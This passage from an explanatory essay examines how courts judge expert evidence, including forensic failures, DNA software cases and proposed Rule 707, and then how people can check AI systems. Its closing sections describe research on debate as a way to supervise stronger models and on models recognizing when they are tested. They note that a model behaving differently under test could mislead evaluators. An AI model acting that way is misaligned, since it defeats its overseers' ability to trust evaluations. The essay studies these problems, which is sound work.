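Education also works better for some questions than for others. In experiments that Cheng cites, mock jurors understood evidence about mitochondrial DNA and took account of criticism that a study lacked a control group, but they tended to miss confounding factors. A juror can't learn to read bullet scratches in an afternoon, but it is much easier to learn why an examiner should have to pass a test before claiming to read them.

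### The signs in six cases

The table applies Goldman's signs to the main forensic failures and to the dispute over firearms evidence. "Misled" means the sign gave a court reason to trust bad evidence, and "warned" means it gave reason for doubt.

| Case | Arguments | Agreement | Credentials | Interests | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bite marks | Misled: jurors could see a resemblance | Misled: examiners accepted the method | Misled: board certification | Warned: some often worked for prosecutors | Warned, but consisted of little more than a small 1975 test |
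| Hair | Misled: many features agreed | Mixed: examiners trusted the method but knew it couldn't identify one person | Misled: FBI expertise | Warned, mildly: examiners worked for the FBI | None until DNA checks in the late 1990s |
| Willingham fire | Misled: a long list of supposed signs | Misled: the defense's own expert agreed | Misled: more than 1,000 fires | Little help | None |
| Charles Smith | Warned where other experts answered him | Misled where colleagues deferred to him | Misled: head of a hospital unit | Misled: he looked impartial | None until the 2005 review |
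| Annie Dookhan | Misled: the paperwork looked normal | Misled: a second chemist confirmed her results | Misled: a false master's degree | Misled: a state chemist with no obvious stake | None: supervisors didn't retest her samples |
| Firearms | Unclear: the standard is vague | Unclear: examiners and outside scientists disagree | Unclear | Warned, mildly: many examiners work for police | Useful averages, but few records for individual examiners |

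Credentials misled courts in all five failures. They may well keep out many worse witnesses, but a set of cases where something went wrong wouldn't show that. Still, the law requires every expert to be qualified, so a judge who has already applied that rule learns little more from the witness's résumé.

An expert's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Manuel Vasquez said that fire doesn't lie, and Smith was 99 percent sure that a baby's death wasn't an accident. Neither had a record of correct answers to justify such certainty.

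Agreement among experts misled courts when the experts had trained together or deferred to each other. It was most informative in the Timmins case, where the judge heard from experts outside Smith's circle. A tested track record would have helped in every case, but nobody had collected one for most of these experts.

### Cheng's consensus rule

Cheng accepts that outsiders can't judge scientific arguments and proposes that courts stop asking them to. If jurors found that the relevant expert community believed a specialized fact, they would have to treat it as established. In a drug case, they would ask whether scientists believe the drug causes the disease, not whether it does. To answer, they could use reports by scientific bodies, reviews of the research, and witnesses describing their colleagues' views.

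Cheng's proposal resembles Frye but gives the jury a different role. Under Frye, a judge decides whether a method is generally accepted, and jurors may then disregard the expert. Cheng would have the jury decide what the expert community believes and then follow that belief. Frye also excludes methods whose acceptance is in dispute, whereas Cheng would leave questions that divide the experts to the jury.

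Some states have used a similar rule. In the 1940s a California jury found that Charlie Chaplin was a child's father even though blood tests had ruled him out. A man with type O blood can't be the father of a type B child whose mother is type A. Reformers responded with a model law that required courts to find that a man wasn't the father if all the experts concluded this from the tests.

Paternity testing suited this rule because blood groups follow well-tested laws of inheritance. Bite-mark examiners also agreed that their method worked, and they were wrong. Cheng concedes that his rule would have left them unchecked before the criticism began. He replies that other rules did no better, and that courts can't be blamed for a problem nobody knew about.

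That reply is too generous to the courts. Anyone could have asked for an error rate, and David Whittaker published his test of bite marks in pigskin in the same year as *People v. Marx*. Cheng's rule might have made matters worse. For facts specific to one case, he suggests that jurors could identify the method accepted by the expert community and then defer to the expert's application of it. In a 1980s bite-mark trial, this could have required a skeptical juror to accept the match.

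Cheng thinks the 2009 National Academies report created enough disagreement that traditional examiners can no longer claim deference, but he would still let juries hear their testimony. A defendant would be better off under Rule 702 if the judge made prosecutors show that the method was reliable.

The sociologist Robert Evans and two colleagues want to keep the admissibility hearing and have judges use the expert consensus to decide who may testify (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024, *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*). A judge could then keep a method that experts reject away from the jury, but would still have to decide whose consensus counts.

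### Whose consensus?

Cheng would settle disputes about the relevant community case by case, and expects more insiders to accept valid outside criticism over time. Acceptance could take decades in a field whose members would lose their work if they agreed with the critics.

Even skeptical judges can misidentify the relevant scientific community. In *Hill* (2023), the Sixth Circuit declined to overturn a conviction based on a bite-mark match. The American Bar Association's *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony* points out that the dissent also treated the bite-mark dentists' own board as that community.

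Which experts to consult depends on the question. Firearms examiners can say which guns leave a right-hand twist on a bullet. But whether examiners can reliably match a bullet to one particular gun is a question about human accuracy, which statisticians and experimental psychologists know more about measuring. They don't need to be able to compare bullets themselves, just as a researcher can test a wine taster without having a good palate.

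Cheng rightly warns that outside critics can miss practical details. For example, firearms examiners had to explain that some laboratories forbid them to rule out a gun. A judge should hear from practitioners about how they work, but shouldn't let them decide alone whether their work is accurate.

### Four guidelines for comparison methods

The review *Science, evidence, law, and justice* observes that police adopted comparison methods because it seemed obvious that people could compare things they see. We find our cars in parking lots and recognize our mothers' voices, but hardly anyone measures how often we get such things wrong.

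Nicholas Scurich, David Faigman and Thomas Albright proposed a framework for judging these methods in 2023. They modeled it on the guidelines that epidemiologists use to decide whether one thing causes another, and offered four considerations:

1. *Plausibility.* Is there a sound theory of why the method should work?
2. *Research design.* Do the studies measure the right skill, under conditions like those of real cases?
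3. *Testability by others.* Can different researchers repeat the studies and get similar results?
4. *Reasoning from groups to individuals.* Is there a valid way to get from general findings to a claim about this particular bullet or hair?

Bite-mark comparison is doubtful even in principle because skin distorts the marks. Firearms comparison is more plausible and has much better studies, but an average error rate doesn't justify an examiner's claim that one particular gun fired the bullet.

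The authors didn't intend these as a checklist with a passing score, which is sensible but leaves judges with a difficult decision. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (2025) notes that laboratories and lawyers have begun to ask how much research is enough.

### What a black-box test can tell an outsider

Albright (2021), in *The US Department of Justice stumbles on visual perception*, treats a forensic examiner as a measuring instrument whose accuracy must be demonstrated. A black-box study tests that accuracy, creating a track record that casework doesn't provide. It lets an outsider check the examiner's answers without knowing how the examiner reached them.

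People's guesses about error rates are a poor substitute for testing. Koehler describes a study that asked people how often examiners err in five forensic fields. The median guesses ranged from one time in 100,000 for document examination to one in 10 million for DNA. When researchers tested firearms examiners, about one in 100 comparisons involving different guns produced a false match.

A short test gives only a rough estimate of an individual examiner's error rate. In the first Ames study, each examiner received ten different-gun problems. An examiner with a true false positive rate of 26 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of completing all ten without a false match. Even an examiner who made no errors on 100 such problems could have a true rate of 3 percent. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 error-free comparisons.

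The test must also resemble the real task, and the closed-set firearms studies did not. The researchers haven't looked at how the examiner reasons, so they can't easily predict how the examiner will perform under new conditions.

Examiners may behave differently when they know they are being tested, for example by taking more care than usual. This is one reason to use blind tests like Houston's.

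Finally, the researchers must know the true answer. This is easy when they fired the bullet themselves, but often impossible when the question is how a child died. They can still use tissue whose history they know to test parts of a pathologist's work, such as telling a bruise from blood that settled after death.

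## Artificial intelligence as an expert source

Researchers can run black-box tests on both firearms examiners and computer programs. Courts have admitted the conclusions of some programs for years, including some that interpret mixed DNA samples. These DNA programs are statistical models far simpler than a chatbot, but nobody could do their calculations by hand, and judges have already had to decide what a defendant may learn about them.

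### DNA mixture software

At each location a laboratory tests, one person's DNA has at most two variants, called alleles. In a small or complex mixture, different people's alleles overlap, faint ones disappear, contamination adds stray ones, and copying the DNA creates false signals. A probabilistic genotyping program considers many combinations of profiles that could have produced the data. It then calculates a likelihood ratio for the proposition that the suspect, rather than a stranger, contributed to the mixture. The ratio depends partly on settings, such as the assumed frequency of stray alleles.

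In October 2011 someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in his apartment in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Nick Hillary, who had briefly lived with the boy and his mother. In *People of the State of New York v. Oral Nicholas Hillary*, trial judge Catena (2016) recounts that the state police laboratory excluded Hillary from every sample it could compare except scrapings from the boy's fingernails, where it could neither include nor exclude him. A Pittsburgh company, Cybergenetics, analyzed the data with its program TrueAllele and got an inconclusive result. After Hillary's indictment, the laboratory sent its data to a New Zealand institute that used a rival program, STRmix. According to Law & Crime, only the STRmix analysis allegedly matched him.

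In the first email to John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, a prosecutor told him that the case was the murder of a 12-year-old boy and that the DNA seemed consistent with that of the defendant, Hillary. Such information can bias an analyst. STRmix has six settings that each laboratory should determine by testing its own samples. The New York laboratory hadn't done so, so Buckleton took values from other sources and relied on the program to tolerate small inaccuracies. He set the rate of stray alleles to zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary.

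Catena found that STRmix was generally accepted, as the Frye test requires, but excluded its results because nobody had validated it for that laboratory's data. He acquitted Hillary in September 2016. Both companies then claimed some vindication. STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* emphasizes the finding of general acceptance. Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) says the case exposed STRmix's "inadequacy" and that TrueAllele had shown Hillary's DNA wasn't there, although the judge had called that result inconclusive.

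Catena never decided which program was right. Two sound programs can disagree if their users choose different data or settings, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either had a bug. Somebody would have to run both on similar mixtures of DNA from known people to find out which was more accurate.

### Access to the source code

In April 2017 two gunmen fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask, but the DNA on the revolver was too poor for that method, so prosecutors turned to a program called TrueAllele. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, vouched for the program at a Frye hearing. The defense asked for its source code, and the trial judge refused.

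The appeals court reversed that decision in the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It held that a defendant who shows a particular need may examine the code, along with records of testing and bugs, under an order that protects the company's secrets. The judge should consider four things:

1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
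2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property;
4. anything else particular to the case.

The defense had declined to rely on validation studies that Perlin had taken part in, and no independent group had checked whether the code implemented the method correctly. The court also cited errors that outsiders had found in other programs, including a breathalyzer's software, STRmix, and a New York City DNA program used in thousands of prosecutions. STRmix (2021) complained that some briefs in the case had misdescribed its software.

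Reading the code can reveal a bug that testing missed, but it can't show how often a program without bugs gives misleading answers about a faint mixture. PCAST had wanted outsiders to check both the method and the code. The judges in *Pickett* also misdescribed the likelihood ratio. They wrote that it compares the probability that the suspect was a contributor with the probability that someone else was, which is the prosecutor's fallacy.

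New York's highest court was more deferential, holding in *People v. John Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022) that the trial court had not abused its discretion in finding TrueAllele's approach generally accepted.

Source code would be less useful with a large AI model, because the model's behavior depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training. An expert could read every line of the code without learning why the model picked one face out of a thousand. The defense would learn more by running its own tests on the model.

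### Proposed Rule 707

Buckleton and Perlin at least testified, so lawyers could question them. But suppose a police officer runs a photograph through facial-recognition software and tells the jury whose face it matched. The officer may not know how the software works. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) explains that Rule 702 covers experts who rely on AI, but doesn't clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. A party with an unreliable system might therefore avoid scrutiny by not calling an expert.

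In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Furman now chairs, recommended publishing a draft Rule 707 for comment (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025). The draft covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert. If Rule 702 would have applied to the same conclusion from a human witness, the party would have to meet that rule's four conditions.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. WLF (2026), a legal foundation, pointed out that the term would literally cover a computer printout. Others wanted the rule to require advance notice, or to set standards written for machines instead of borrowing those for human experts. According to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules already handle sophisticated computer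 analysis.

Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. According to Furman, a few saw nothing to fix and wanted the committee to wait and see how AI develops. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The Justice Department opposed the rule. Some critics feared it would encourage lawyers to use AI evidence without a human expert, but the law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her answer is convincing, because a rule that adds conditions to a practice doesn't make it easier.

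In May 2026 the committee discussed a new draft, which replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and required notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances," a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges ask these questions, among others:

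- Do the training data represent the population involved in the case?
- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances like those of the case?
- What records does the system keep, and can somebody reproduce the output?
- Have evaluators independent of the developer tested it, and can the opposing side get access to it?

The note says judges should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, but it lets a party overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing a low error rate. Since even the developers of large AI models can't fully explain a particular answer, that exception could matter more than the general rule. The exception is sensible because a good test is stronger evidence of accuracy than an expert's plausible explanation.

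One remaining weakness of the draft is its definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set, and so could include fairly simple software. Another is that an expert may satisfy the judge before trial without appearing in front of the jury. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter from a civil litigation group, asks whether the other side can meaningfully test such evidence at trial.

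Instead of sending the new draft out for comment, the committee planned to consult technology experts at its fall meeting on October 15, 2026. Rule 707 remains a proposal, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The rule can't take effect soon even if the committee revives it. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away.

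### Bellin's hearsay alternative

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would fill the same gap by expanding the definition of hearsay to cover an AI system's statements, according to *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). The hearsay rule generally bars a witness from telling the jury what another person said outside court as proof that it was true, because nobody can cross-examine that person. But no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT had concluded the defendant was guilty. Under Bellin's proposal, judges could use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit.

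This has the advantage of excluding the officer's testimony by default, without a hearing on how ChatGPT works. Furman reports that the committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That argument concerns the current rule, which Bellin wants to change.

The hearsay exceptions cause more trouble. Haub Advocacy, a law school blog, objected in 2025 that most of them assume a human speaker. For example, courts admit what someone blurts out during a startling event because the shock leaves little time to invent a lie, but an AI system doesn't get startled. Judges could use the residual exception for trustworthy statements, but they would have to decide whether the system was reliable, as under Rule 707.

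Bellin's proposal would also leave experts free to rely on AI, because they may base opinions on hearsay that others in their field would reasonably use. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth argues more broadly that evidence law gives people too few ways to challenge information whose flaws cross-examination can't expose. Treating that information as hearsay wouldn't give them the missing ways to test it.

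### Claims an outsider can check

These proposals assume that some human expert could, in principle, assess the system's work. If a system is better at a subject than every available expert, the court can't ask a more qualified witness to correct it. How much this matters depends on the kind of claim.

Mathematics is the easiest case. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs settling a question about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Someone still has to confirm that the statement given to Lean matches the theorem and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. After that, a mathematician can accept the result without following the argument or trusting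 the system that wrote it.

A few courtroom claims can be checked in a similar way. If an AI system tells detectives where to find a stolen car, they can go and look. If they find it, the jury can rely on the car itself as evidence and doesn't need to hear about the system.

Other claims can be measured but not proved. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models. Other researchers can rerun the measurements, but Anthropic cautions that its evaluations are "only proxies for real-world misalignment," so a better score may not mean better behavior in practice.

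Research judgment is much harder to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the team kept only the judgments the researchers held strongly. The team estimated that a human expert would pick the preferred proposal in 77 percent of the 92 resulting pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it in 60 percent.

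Sixty percent of 92 pairs is about 55, and someone tossing a coin would get at least that many right about 4 percent of the time. The best-scoring of several models will also look a little better than it is. In November, Sarah Wang reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance on the same test.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong. A model with better judgment than theirs would score lower for disagreeing with them. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) therefore did not treat researchers' own choices of what to study next as correct. They recorded where models consistently chose something else, and found signs that different models shared some of these preferences. Models might share a preference because it is good or because they learned the same mistake from similar training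 data.

Two other studies suggest that AI is unlikely to have superior judgment for now. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from literature available in 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. When experts rated both without knowing which were which, the AI proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success. The experts gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, although a good idea that they failed to recognize would also get a low rating. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents proposed inexpensive experiments, predicted the results and chose among their own proposals. They were worse at judging the experiments than at proposing them. This design has the advantage of testing predictions against experimental results instead of expert opinion.

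### Letting two models argue

When a judge can't evaluate an expert's testimony on their own, an opposing expert may help, as happened in the trial of the Timmins babysitter. AI researchers have tested a version of this called debate, in which two capable models argue for different answers and a weaker model or a person decides which answer is right.

In the best-known early experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote passages, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Model judges chose the right answer 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without help. Human judges scored 88 percent, compared with 60 percent without help.

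These judges lacked information that a genuine quotation can supply, but a judge can also have all the evidence and not understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, using weaker models as judges. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from one model assigned at random to argue for a right or wrong answer. But when they already had all the information, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when answering alone.

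Results from 2025 were also mixed. Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change after hearing from either one AI adviser or two opposing ones. Debate improved accuracy by roughly 4 to 10 percentage points over a single adviser and helped some people who were initially skeptical of mainstream science.

Joshua Engels and colleagues studied larger gaps in ability by having models play four games in which one side tried to supervise a stronger opponent. They then estimated the chance of successful supervision across a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale. At that gap, a stronger chess player would be expected to score about 91 percent. The estimated chance of success was about 52 percent in a debate game and between 9 and 14 percent in the other three, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in computer code. The estimates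 fell as the gap grew.

A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake in an argument so long that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find it. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one model breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that honest debaters can win under this procedure without vastly more computation than their opponents, provided small changes in the estimates don't change the outcome. Researchers would have to test whether real disputes meet that condition.

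Debate is promising when one side can point to something the judge can verify. It offers less protection when the judge can't understand either side's evidence, the same problem that led judges to rely on human experts' credentials and demeanor.

### Models compared with human experts

An AI model is as opaque to a jury as an examiner's comparison of two bullets, and its developer has an interest in vouching for it, as Perlin had with TrueAllele. Goldman's signs of expertise are therefore about as useful for judging AI as they were for judging human experts. Fluent arguments are especially weak evidence of expertise, because a language model can write them for either side.

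A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test questions and ordinary conversations and asked them to identify the tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently during it, but if it does, its results could be misleading. Testers can disguise the questions as ordinary work, as Houston's crime laboratory does with its blind samples, but this may be difficult with a system that is better than they are at spotting small differences.

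A model can be tested faster than a human examiner. An examiner might need years to make the roughly 3,000 error-free comparisons that would show an error rate below one in 1,000. A laboratory could run that many on a model in a day if it had enough different samples with known answers. Repeating the same question 3,000 times would show only whether the model is consistent. Developers also replace their models often, and one version's test results may not apply to the next.

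Agreement between copies of a model is poor evidence that they are right. If the model misreads a certain kind of image because of how it was trained, a thousand copies will probably misread it too. Using a competitor's model as a check helps less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

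A flaw in a popular AI model could affect cases in every court that uses it, whereas a careless examiner affects one laboratory's cases. If laboratories kept good records, though, they could find the affected cases by searching for the model's name and version, which nobody can do for old bite-mark cases.

Testing is least helpful when nobody knows the right answer, such as which research proposal will turn out to be better. Testers can hide a known flaw in a proposal to see whether the model notices it, or wait for an experiment's result. Both methods test part of the model's judgment, but a good score on questions people can answer is only indirect evidence of how well the model handles questions they can't.
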